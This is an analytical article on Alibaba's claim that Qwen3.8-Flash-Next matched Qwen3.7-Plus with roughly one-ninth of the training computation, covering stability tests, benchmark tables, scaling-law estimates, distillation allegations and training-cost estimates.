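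The extra updates did not lower the final loss. One run with warmup ended with a loss 0.00025 higher than the run that used full-size batches throughout, and another, with a lower learning rate, ended 0.00035 higher. Both differences are within the normal variation between runs. The runs with warmup briefly had the lower loss after reaching full batch size, since they had made more updates, but this advantage disappeared as the learning rate fell towards the end. The team therefore used no batch-size warmup for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

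Khona and colleagues at Nvidia recommend warmup with Muon, but for much larger batches. They increased the batch size from 2 million tokens to 50 or 75 million. They compared these runs with smaller-batch runs that had no warmup, so their results don't separate the effect of warmup from that of batch size. Warmup may still be useful at those sizes.

### Stress tests

During a long training run, the loss sometimes jumps suddenly, which is called a loss spike. The model often recovers within a few hundred updates, but sometimes the loss keeps rising and the run is ruined. Developers reduce this risk with gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose overall size exceeds a threshold. Small experiments are usually too short to show these problems.

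The Qwen team provoked loss spikes by setting the learning rate far too high and keeping it there. It trained three versions of a model with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active: the Qwen3.5 design with AdamW, the same design with Muon, and Muon with Gated Residual. It counted an update as a spike if the loss was more than 0.1 above the median of a 201-update window.

At twice the best learning rate, the AdamW version had 4.3 spikes per 10,000 updates, and both Muon versions had 0.2. At four times the best rate, the AdamW version had 183, and the version with Muon and Gated Residual had none. The AdamW version also exceeded the clipping threshold on 213 of 19,932 updates. Neither Muon version did, so Muon seems to account for much of the improvement in this test.

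The gate that controls what each layer reads in Gated Residual also makes training more stable by itself. The team separately compared models that differed only in whether they had such a gate, training them with AdamW at three times the best learning rate. The gate cut the spikes from 32.0 to 3.2 per 10,000 updates, and the number of times the gradient exceeded the clipping threshold from 256 to 20.

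Qiu and colleagues explain this with activation outliers, a few extremely large values among the numbers a model passes between layers. When a layer rescales its input to a standard size, one huge value shrinks all the others. A model without gates can learn to use outliers to turn signals down, but that makes it fragile, whereas a gate turns signals down directly. In the tests, the gated model at three times the best learning rate had smaller outliers than the ungated model at the normal rate.

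These experiments measure a safety margin. They don't show that the older design was unstable at normal settings, and the team used that design as the standard to match because it had already worked at full scale. The wider margin is useful mainly because it allows the higher learning rates that the new formula gives.

The margin also held in production. Over the first 276 billion tokens, the team compared Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with two other runs at the same learning rate. A version with Muon but without Gated Residual had gradients about twice as large at the median, and it was the only one of the three to exceed the clipping threshold. The full training run of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next finished without any loss spikes, and it didn't need the limits on attention scores or expert activations that some other developers use to prevent them.

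### What avoided restarts are worth

When a training run goes wrong and doesn't recover, the developers have to return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the problem. They may then skip some of the data or lower the learning rate before continuing. All the computation since the checkpoint is lost, and the chips may stand idle while the developers look for the cause.

None of this appears in a FLOP count calculated from the number of tokens. Suppose a developer trains a model on 12 trillion tokens but has to go back ten times, losing 50 billion tokens of training each time. The developer pays to process 12.5 trillion tokens, about 4% more than planned, but the formula includes only the 12 trillion that the finished model learned from. A failure that a team notices late can cost much more.

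Alibaba probably avoided some of these costs with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, but it hasn't said how often it had to restart training for Qwen3.7-Plus. If that run was also stable, the new design saved nothing here. If it had many restarts, the saving in chip time could be somewhat larger than the saving in FLOPs.

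## Whether the cheaper model matches its predecessor

Alibaba compared the two models before and after post-training. The base models performed about equally well. After post-training, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next did far better on agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. It also ranks above Qwen3.7-Plus in outside tests.

### The base models are about level

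The one-ninth ratio belongs to the base models, which the Qwen team compared on 14 tests. The team put solved examples in front of most questions, five for MMLU and eight for MGSM, so that a base model's natural continuation was an answer. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives these scores:

| Test | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen3.7-Plus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics, several languages) | 89.33 | 85.42 | +3.91 |
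| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 51.36 | 48.42 | +2.94 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 73.23 | 70.90 | +2.33 |
| SWEBench-Pretrain (software repairs) | 50.99 | 49.24 | +1.75 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 90.87 | 89.41 | +1.46 |
| EvalPlus (Python code) | 78.76 | 78.06 | +0.70 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.29 | 92.95 | +0.34 |
| MMMLU (MMLU in other languages) | 84.86 | 84.53 | +0.33 |
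| MMLU (academic subjects) | 90.36 | 90.43 | −0.07 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.42 | 51.52 | −0.10 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge, several languages) | 78.40 | 78.90 | −0.50 |
| MMLU-Redux (corrected version of MMLU) | 90.68 | 91.47 | −0.79 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 72.78 | 74.38 | −1.60 |
| MultiPL-E (code in eight languages) | 79.09 | 81.68 | −2.59 |

Qwen3.8-Flash leads Qwen3.7-Plus on eight tests and trails on six, and its average is 76.8 against 76.2. A difference this small is probably noise. The four closely matched models in the team's learning-rate experiment differed by up to 3.4 points on a single test, GSM8K. Those models had much less training, so their scores may have been less steady, but only four of the 14 gaps in the table exceed two points.

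However, the tests do separate weaker models from stronger ones. The base version of Qwen3.8-27B averages 72.1. It scores below Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on all 14 tests, by 12 points on MATH, and below Qwen3.7-Plus on 11. If training with a ninth of the computation had lowered the new model's scores by several points on every test, the drop would have been visible in these results.

Two of the new model's leads are less reliable than they look. The SuperGPQA lead depends on the unexplained drop since the February base model, which scored more than six points higher than Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The other lead is on SWEBench-Pretrain, the team's own test, in which the model receives a description of a software problem and the relevant files and writes a patch. The score is how closely the text of the patch resembles the one a programmer wrote. The team doesn't run the code, so a correct patch written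 differently loses marks.

Neither problem changes the overall result much. "About as good" is a fair description of the base models, and "better" would go too far.

### The finished models are far apart

The model card, which Unsloth reproduces, compares the models after post-training. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next leads Qwen3.7-Plus on all 12 language benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Plus |
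|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (agentic coding) | 58.7 | 42.2 | 16.5 |
| JobBench (professional tasks) | 55.7 | 33.4 | 27.6 |
| Toolathlon Verified (tool use) | 73.5 | 67.1 | 50.6 |
| Agents' Last Exam (solved at first attempt) | 24.3 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| CoWorkBench (office work) | 73.9 | 70.7 | 65.1 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (writing whole code repositories) | 48.1 | 42.3 | 41.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro (agentic coding) | 62.5 | 61.7 | 55.8 |
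| SWE-bench Multilingual (software engineering) | 81.0 | 73.8 | 75.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (competitive coding) | 91.9 | 90.3 | 89.6 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 81.3 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 35.9 | 30.8 | 34.7 |

In the last four rows, where the model mostly answers questions, the lead is between 1.2 and 2.3 points. On the eight agent and coding-agent benchmarks above them, it ranges from 5 to 42 points.

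The vision benchmarks follow the same pattern. On OSWorld 2.0, where a model operates a computer through its screen, Qwen3.8-Flash completed 19.4% of tasks and Qwen3.7-Plus completed 2.8%. On LVBench, which asks questions about long videos, they scored 76.6 and 76.2 respectively. Qwen3.7-Plus scored higher in only one result, 85.8 against 84.6 on the chart-reading test CharXiv. When both models could run code to analyse the charts, Qwen3.7-Plus scored almost five points lower than Qwen3.8-Flash.

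Alibaba has apparently published no separate scores for the production version. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), the Qwen team's report on a related model for sound and video, has a column for Qwen3.8-Flash, but every score in it matches the model card's score for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

### Newer post-training explains much of the gap

The base models scored almost the same on software repairs, but the finished models are 42 points apart on DeepSWE, so most of that gap probably comes from something done after pre-training.

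Qwen3.8-27B's results support this explanation. Its base model scores about four points lower on average than that of Qwen3.7-Plus, but the finished model beats Qwen3.7-Plus on nine of the 12 language benchmarks. Across the eight agent benchmarks, its average gain over Qwen3.7-Plus is half as large as that of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It achieves this without the new architecture's lookup table or sparse attention. According to Nguyen and Trinh, it has the older mix of three Gated DeltaNet layers to one full-attention layer. The two newer models belong to the same generation, so they presumably share much of their post-training.

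Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Qwen3.7-Plus performed about equally on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, until they were given a code interpreter, a tool for running small programs. Without it, the new model scored 90.6 and the old one 90.3. With it, the new model's score rose to 95.7 and the old one's fell to 88.7. The older model could solve the problems but seems not to have learned to use the tool well.

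DeepSeek had a similar result that summer. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that another round of fine-tuning, with no change to the architecture, made its small model, V4-Flash, score higher than the larger V4-Pro on independent tests.

Pre-training may still have contributed. None of the 14 base tests requires a model to use tools over many steps, so they could miss an advantage that appears only in agent work. The new architecture may also respond better to post-training, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beats Qwen3.8-27B on every language benchmark. But the agent scores are poor evidence for or against the cost claim, because they depend on post-training, and the one-ninth ratio excludes post-training costs.

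### Limits of Alibaba's tests

The Qwen team ran nearly all of these tests itself and chose which ones to publish. Two of the agent benchmarks, CoWorkBench and the vision benchmark RecreationBench, are in-house. The team also corrected faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro and wrong answers in MathVision. It re-ran the other models on the corrected SWE-bench Pro tasks but used the published score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The nine-point lead over Claude on that benchmark therefore compares results on two different sets of tasks.

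Some choices made the comparison fairer. For MathVision, the team tried two prompts on rival models and reported the better result, but used one fixed prompt for its own model. The model card also includes NL2Repo-Bench and Agents' Last Exam, two benchmarks on which DeepSeek's V4-Flash beats Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

Agent scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, runs its commands and returns the results. For DeepSWE, the team tried two harnesses, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, and reported each model's higher score. *JFinBench* (2026), an outside benchmark based on Japanese financial certification exams, shows how much the harness can matter. Under three harnesses, Qwen3.8-Flash scored between 81.8 and 85.9, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 ranged from 43.9 to 74.7. Qwen3.7-Plus's 16.5 on DeepSWE could therefore be low partly because the model works badly with both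 harnesses.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beats Claude Opus 4.6 on eight of the nine language benchmarks for which the model card gives scores for both models. But Opus 4.6 was old by the time of the release. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*, from the same month, already compares Alibaba's largest model with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Comparing the new model with Opus 4.6 makes it look closer to the frontier than it was, but doesn't affect the comparison with Qwen3.7-Plus.

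### Outside measurements

The testing firm Artificial Analysis has measured both models with version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index, which combines ten evaluations. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* gives the new model 40 points, eight more than Claude Sonnet 5 at that setting. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) vs. Qwen3.7 Plus* gives the old one 26. The ten components are:

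| Evaluation | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (agentic knowledge work, Elo) | 1587 | 913 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (agentic work tasks, Elo) | 1647 | 886 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 56% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 (command-line work) | 25% | 1% |
| AA-LCR v1.1 (reasoning over long texts) | 80% | 73% |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 51% | 46% |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 16% | 12% |
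| Humanity's Last Exam | 38% | 36% |
| CritPt (physics) | 11% | 9% |
| AA-Omniscience (reliability of knowledge) | −10 | 1 |

Elo is a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. On the usual scale, the 761-point gap on GDPval-AA means the higher-rated model wins about 99 comparisons in 100.

These results agree with Alibaba's. The new model is far ahead on the four agent evaluations and slightly to moderately ahead on five others. The Terminal-Bench scores make it unlikely that an unsuitable harness explains the whole gap on DeepSWE. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* puts Qwen3.8-27B at 34, apparently on the same version of the index, so it again scores between the other two despite having the weakest base model.

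AA-Omniscience is the one evaluation on which Qwen3.7-Plus is ahead. It rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise declining to answer, so a negative score means more wrong answers than right ones. Qwen3.8-Flash may have stored fewer facts, since it has less than a third as many parameters outside its lookup table, or it may guess more often instead of declining to answer. MMLU and similar tests wouldn't reveal the second problem because they don't penalise guessing.

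#### The new model also works longer

Part of the lead comes from generating more tokens per task. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next averaged 108,000 in the Artificial Analysis tests, including its reasoning, compared with 36,000 for Qwen3.7-Plus. Each of its tokens takes about a third as much computation, so by this average the two models used about the same amount. Artificial Analysis weights the average by each evaluation's share of the index. The unweighted totals for the whole suite were 245 million and 135 million tokens, which means the new model used about two-thirds as much computation as Qwen3.7-Plus. It was also slower, taking 24 minutes per task compared with ten.

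Longer reasoning can raise scores a great deal. Nguyen and Trinh report that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-2 puzzle benchmark, measured Qwen3.8-27B at 22.8% on the low reasoning setting and 42.4% on the highest. Models across the Qwen3.8 generation seem to work longer than earlier ones. The Decoder reports that Qwen3.8 Max took 64 steps per task on GDPval-AA, while its predecessor took 14.

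So the gap of 14 index points doesn't measure how much Alibaba's pre-training improved. Raschka (2026) points out that training data, post-training, tool use, reasoning settings and test-time computation can all affect scores on the index, as can the architecture.

Scores are also comparable only within one version of the index. In *Qwen3.8 Flash and the New Economics of Sovereign AI*, the translation-company founder Herranz (2026) cites a score of 56 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, read on 29 August. Comparing that score with the later 26 for Qwen3.7-Plus would more than double the gap, but much of the difference would come from changes to the tests.

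#### Tests without a direct comparison

Other outside results cover only one side of the comparison. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* scores the February model at 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI seems to have published no score for Qwen3.7-Plus or Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

On ARC-AGI-2, Nguyen and Trinh scored 56.67 with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, even after deleting many of its experts, and 44.03 with Qwen3.8-27B. The set-ups differed, and most of Qwen3.8-27B's improvement from its first score of 26.81 came from the way they ran it. The scores still rank the two models in the same order as Alibaba's tables.

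*PersonaScienceBench* (2026), which tests scientific agents working with simulated researchers, found that the production version of Qwen3.8-Flash failed to submit an answer in 180 of 878 scored episodes (21%), compared with 13% for an earlier version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash. An average score can hide this kind of unreliability. However, the failures were concentrated in one of the benchmark's five settings, so the rate may not apply to other work.

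Herranz points out that there is much less evidence about translation and multilingual fluency than about coding and agent work. Three of the 14 tests of the base model cover several human languages. The new model led by small-to-moderate margins on two of them and trailed slightly on the third. The model card has no such test for the finished model; the languages in SWE-bench Multilingual are programming languages.

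## How far the listed changes explain the saving

A model with a third of the active parameters, trained on a third of the text, would normally be worse than its predecessor. The base models of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Qwen3.7-Plus are about level, so something compensated for the smaller size and shorter training. Alibaba credits the new architecture and training recipe as a whole. In the press text that 紫牛新闻 printed, the company says that developing the two together greatly improved convergence efficiency, which is how fast the loss falls during training. Judging whether that is enough requires knowing how much worse the new model would otherwise have been.

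### How much worse the cheaper model should have been

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula for this in 2022, after training more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text.

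Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the formula again to 240 of the results, which they read off a published chart. They got different constants, partly because the original team's fitting program had stopped too early:

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

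Alibaba has not published the token counts, so the following calculation assumes 36 trillion for Qwen3.7-Plus, the size of the Qwen3 text collection, and 12 trillion for the new model. With the newer constants, the text penalties are:

2085.43 / (36 × 10¹²)^0.3658 ≈ 0.023

2085.43 / (12 × 10¹²)^0.3658 ≈ 0.034

Dropping two-thirds of the text therefore raises the loss by only 0.011, or by 0.021 with the original constants. The same proportional cut from 300 billion to 100 billion tokens would raise it by 0.065 to 0.081, because the first few hundred billion tokens lower a model's loss much more than the last few trillion.

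The result doesn't depend heavily on the assumed token counts. If Alibaba used half as many tokens as assumed for both models, the increase would be 0.015 to 0.025. The real counts could also be higher, which would make the increase smaller, since Alibaba Cloud said that Qwen3.5 trained on significantly more text and image tokens than Qwen3.

Reducing the size of the model probably does more damage:

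| Change | Increase in loss, original constants | Increase in loss, newer constants |
|---|---|---|
| 36 to 12 trillion tokens | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 17 to 6 billion active parameters | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 397 to 125 billion total parameters | 0.023 | 0.022 |

The last two rows are alternatives. Hoffmann and colleagues trained dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so their formula has only one parameter count, N. A mixture of experts probably performs between a dense model the size of its active parameters and one the size of its total parameters. Adding the penalty for training on less text gives a combined increase of between 0.03 and 0.08.

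Training on less text does relatively little harm because Alibaba uses so much of it. With the newer constants, the lowest loss for a given amount of computation comes at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the original advice on this ratio robust. Under the assumed counts, both Qwen models trained on about 2,000 tokens per active parameter, so far past the optimum that the last tokens add little. Developers train for this long because a small model trained on more text is cheaper to run than a large one trained on less.

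All these numbers are rough estimates. The largest models behind the formula had about 16 billion parameters, and the longest runs used 500 billion tokens, so 36 trillion tokens is 72 times the longest run. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the starting values in the standard fitting procedure are entirely heuristic. Losses also depend on the text and the vocabulary. Several of the Qwen team's test models finished with losses below 1.6, which is lower than either value of E and would be impossible if the formula applied to them directly.

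An increase of 0.01 to 0.02 could still matter, because in the Qwen team's learning-rate test, a gap of 0.008 accompanied a four-point difference in average score.

### What the new design made up for

The Qwen team's closest test of the design at full scale covers the first 276 billion tokens of training. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the team compares three runs with the same text in the same order, the same learning-rate schedule and the same optimiser:

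| Run | Loss compared with the first run |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 design with Muon | – |
| Qwen3.5 design with Muon and Gated Residual | −0.026 |
| Full Qwen3.8-Flash-Next recipe | −0.058 |

The full recipe lowered the loss by a further 0.032 after Gated Residual. This drop can't all be credited to the n-gram lookup table, because the full recipe also included a refined version of Gated Residual.

The total improvement is about the right size to explain why the new model matches Qwen3.7-Plus. It equals the formula's penalty for going from 17 to 6 billion active parameters, which would leave only the penalty for training on less text to make up. The exact match is a coincidence, since the two losses come from different text and different kinds of model. But if the design had lowered the loss by only 0.005, Alibaba's explanation would be hard to believe.

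Other changes could explain part of the remainder. In the team's tests, the larger batches and higher learning rate lowered the loss by about 0.007, but only compared with settings meant for the older design. If Muon saves 10 to 20% of the tokens, that would lower the loss by less than 0.005 in such a long run, according to the formula.

#### Limits of the comparison

If the full run used 12 trillion tokens, the production comparison covers its first 2.3%, when the learning rate was still high. The team's tests of batch-size warmup showed that early leads don't always last. Gated Residual's advantage may last longer, because it lowered the loss by 0.027 in a smaller model after 560 billion tokens, about as much as it did in the production comparison after half as many tokens.

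The comparison also can't show what Muon contributed, because the first run already used it. If Alibaba had better training text in 2026 than when it trained Qwen3.7-Plus, all three runs benefited equally, so the comparison doesn't measure that benefit either.

Qiu and colleagues do not report fully training a model with 6 billion active parameters, the Qwen3.5 design and the old optimiser on the text used for Qwen3.8-Flash. The new design and recipe would explain most of the saving if that model scored well below Qwen3.7-Plus, but if it came close, Alibaba could have had most of the saving without them.

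At full size, this experiment would cost about as much as training Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, so the team understandably didn't report one. A small version would be affordable, since the team's batch-size tests, with 0.89 billion active parameters and 4 trillion tokens, each took about 5% of the computation of a 12-trillion-token production run.

SemiAnalysis describes each of the four architectural changes as reducing a different cost of serving the model. This doesn't contradict Alibaba, since a change can reduce both training and serving costs. But it fits the results for Qwen Sparse Attention, which the team added late in training and which saved little training computation. Of the four, only Gated Residual and the lookup table have a measured effect on loss large enough to help explain the ninefold figure.

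#### The gap may not be fully closed

The listed changes may also need to account for less of the saving than Alibaba's claim implies, because the new model may be slightly worse than its predecessor. The February base model scored higher than Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on ten of the 12 tests for which Alibaba has published both scores. Its average was 79.1, compared with 77.9, though about half of that difference comes from the doubtful SuperGPQA scores.

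Small differences in quality correspond to large differences in computation. According to the formula, applied to active parameters, a model of the older design could reach a loss 0.02 higher than Qwen3.7-Plus's with about half the computation. If Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's loss were higher by that amount, its real gain in efficiency would be between fourfold and fivefold instead of 8.5-fold. Benchmark averages are too noisy to rule out a gap of this size.

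### Better training text

The calculation above assumes that both models learned from text of the same quality. A developer who keeps only a third of a collection can remove duplicates, spam and badly extracted pages, which saves computation, possibly without making the model worse. A model could therefore learn as much from 12 trillion carefully chosen tokens as from 36 trillion less carefully chosen ones.

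Alibaba has attributed an earlier gain to training data. Alibaba Cloud said it trained Qwen3.5 on a larger amount of data, with more on science, reasoning and many languages, "under stricter filtering". It said these changes enabled the 397-billion-parameter model to match the base version of Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters. Qwen3.5 also had a new architecture, so the data may not explain the whole gain.

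Qiu and colleagues don't describe where the training text for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next came from or how it was filtered. They also don't mention synthetic data, which is text that another model has written or rewritten. For example, a developer can have a model expand a bare answer to a mathematics problem into a full solution, so that the new model is trained on every step. Such text can be much more useful per token than an average web page, and the new model's FLOP count doesn't include the computation used to generate it.

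The base models' scores do not clearly show a change in the training text. Adding much more synthetic mathematics and code should have raised scores most in those subjects, but Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beat Qwen3.7-Plus on only some of the mathematics and coding tests and trailed it on MATH and MultiPL-E.

Better text therefore remains a plausible explanation, but nobody outside Alibaba can measure its effect. It could offset the penalty of 0.01 to 0.02 for training on less text, and perhaps more. Alibaba could settle much of this by publishing the token counts and saying whether the training text for both models came from the same collection.

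### Learning from larger models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It can reduce the training a smaller model needs, especially if the developer owns the stronger model. The smaller model can then learn from the probabilities the stronger one assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the single token that follows in the text.

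Alibaba has a suitable teacher in Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters according to the press text. But Qiu and colleagues use the word "distillation" only for training the indexer in Qwen Sparse Attention. They don't say whether Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was distilled from a larger Qwen model.

#### The allegations about Claude

The US company Anthropic has accused Alibaba of distilling its Claude models without permission. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter dated 10 June 2026, in which Anthropic attributed the activity to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

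In September, Anthropic reported a much larger figure of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July that it attributed to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to a Reuters story carried by the US radio station WDEZ. Anthropic alleged that the aim was to improve the Qwen models. This period overlaps with the one covered by the earlier figure, so the two figures can't be added together.

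Two days earlier, three US agencies had issued a joint warning naming Alibaba and five other Chinese companies. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the companies extracted billions of tokens, starting in 2024.

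Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and it had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times by the time Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's development. China's commerce ministry has rejected similar US accusations against Moonshot AI and argued that companies in both countries use distillation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

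Even if the allegations are accurate, they probably explain little of the saving in pre-training. At an assumed average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, 151 million exchanges would amount to about 300 billion tokens, or 2.5% of a 12-trillion-token run. The agencies' "billions" would be a much smaller share. Neither amount could replace the 24 trillion tokens that Alibaba would have saved if the run was that size. However, a small amount of very good text near the end of pre-training can raise test scores more than its share suggests.

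Claude's answers would be more useful in post-training, as worked examples of using tools and completing long tasks. They could therefore help explain why Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is so far ahead of Qwen3.7-Plus on agent benchmarks. They would do less to explain why the base models perform about equally well, which is what matters for the one-ninth figure.

### Ninefold in about six months

AI developers regularly find ways to reach the same performance with less computation, so some saving over an older model is normal. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated from 231 models that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the computation needed falls about 2.8-fold per year.

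Later estimates that used other methods are mostly similar. *The Price of Progress* (2025) started from the falling price of running models, removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, and arrived at about threefold per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined many benchmarks into one scale and found rates somewhat higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical review from February 2026, cites a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about fourfold per year.

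MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate. For each capability level, it tracks the models that set a new low for the training computation needed to reach that level, then averages the trends using subjective weights. A LessWrong commenter discussing the post converted the trends for three of the levels into rates of 16- to 26-fold per year and thought those rates reasonable, if perhaps slightly high.

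If Qwen3.7-Plus uses the base model from February, it is about six months older than Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The estimates imply very different gains over that time:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain in six months | Time needed for ninefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold | 25 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 24 months |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 2-fold | 19 months |
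| MIRI | 60-fold | 8-fold | 6 months |

By most estimates, Alibaba made about two years of progress in six months. Only MIRI's rate is high enough to make the claim look ordinary, but it includes gains from post-training, because MIRI used Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which tests finished models. Epoch AI's first estimate covers only pre-training, so it is the better comparison for two base models.

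The release dates may make Alibaba's progress look faster than it was. Developers can't easily change the architecture or optimiser during a long training run, so a new generation often combines several years of research. Researchers had published Alternating Updates in 2023, and Hyper-Connections and Muon in 2024. The Qwen3.5 recipe used none of them, so Alibaba gained from all three at once when it changed to the new design. If training efficiency improves threefold per year, the two years of progress missing from the older model would amount to a ninefold saving.

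Alibaba also chose which models to compare, and companies tend to announce their most favourable comparisons. Epoch AI's rate is an average over many models from many developers, so some improvements from one model to the next should be well above it.

A high rate of progress doesn't show that the architecture was responsible, either. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques as efficiency gains, along with better algorithms. By that definition, a ninefold saving would be real progress even if better data accounted for much of it.

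## Reported costs of other final training runs

Alibaba published a cost ratio but no dollar figure, so comparing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with models whose costs are known requires an estimate. Simple assumptions give about $600,000 for the final training run, but the true figure is probably nearer $1 million because other developers' chips ran more slowly than assumed.

### A dollar estimate

The calculation has three steps:

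1. **Computation:** 6 × 6 billion active parameters × 12 trillion tokens = 4.3 × 10²³ FLOPs. The 12 trillion is the assumption used earlier, a third of the 36 trillion tokens in the Qwen3 text collection.
2. **Chip time:** Suppose each chip completes 400 trillion useful operations per second, about 40% of the maximum for a chip like Nvidia's H100. The run then takes about 300,000 GPU-hours.
3. **Price:** At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $600,000.

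With 17 billion active parameters and 36 trillion tokens, the same method gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for Qwen3.7-Plus. That would take about 2.6 million GPU-hours and cost about $5.1 million. On a cluster of 2,048 chips, Qwen3.7-Plus would take 52 days to train and Qwen3.8-Flash would take six.

DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model provide a check on the assumed speed. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so each chip completed about 340 trillion useful operations per second, 14% fewer than assumed above. At that speed, training Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would have taken 350,000 GPU-hours.

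Llama 4 Maverick, which the US company Meta released in April 2025, is almost the same size as Qwen3.7-Plus, with 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters active. Meta reported using 2.38 million H100-hours to train it on about 22 trillion tokens, which works out at 260 trillion useful operations per second per GPU. At that rate, training Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would have taken about 460,000 GPU-hours.

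Alibaba's chips could also have been faster than this. SemiAnalysis notes that Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 mostly in FP8, an 8-bit number format. An H100 can do up to twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in the more common 16-bit format. But DeepSeek also used FP8 for V3 and reached only 340 trillion operations per second, so the format alone doesn't guarantee a higher speed. Newer chips would do more operations per hour, but an hour on them also costs more.

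### How far the estimate moves

The price of $2 per GPU-hour is DeepSeek's assumed rental price for an H800. Renting chips on demand can cost more. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists prices of $2.49 and $2.69 per H100-hour at the cloud provider RunPod on 28 April 2026. A developer that owns its chips or rents thousands of them for a long time may pay less.

The token count is less certain. According to The Decoder, Alibaba says it trained Qwen3.5 on considerably more data than its predecessor, so 36 trillion tokens may be too low for Qwen3.7-Plus. If Qwen3.7-Plus was instead trained on 45 trillion tokens, the number DeepSeek used for a model in September 2026, the implied count for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would be 15 trillion.

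Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were:

| Assumption | GPU-hours, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Cost, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Cost, Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 300,000 | $0.6 million | $5.1 million |
| 6 and 18 trillion tokens | 150,000 | $0.3 million | $2.6 million |
| 15 and 45 trillion tokens | 375,000 | $0.75 million | $6.4 million |
| 340 trillion operations per second, as for DeepSeek-V3 | 350,000 | $0.7 million | $6.0 million |
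| 260 trillion, as for Llama 4 Maverick | 460,000 | $0.9 million | $7.8 million |
| 200 trillion | 600,000 | $1.2 million | $10.2 million |
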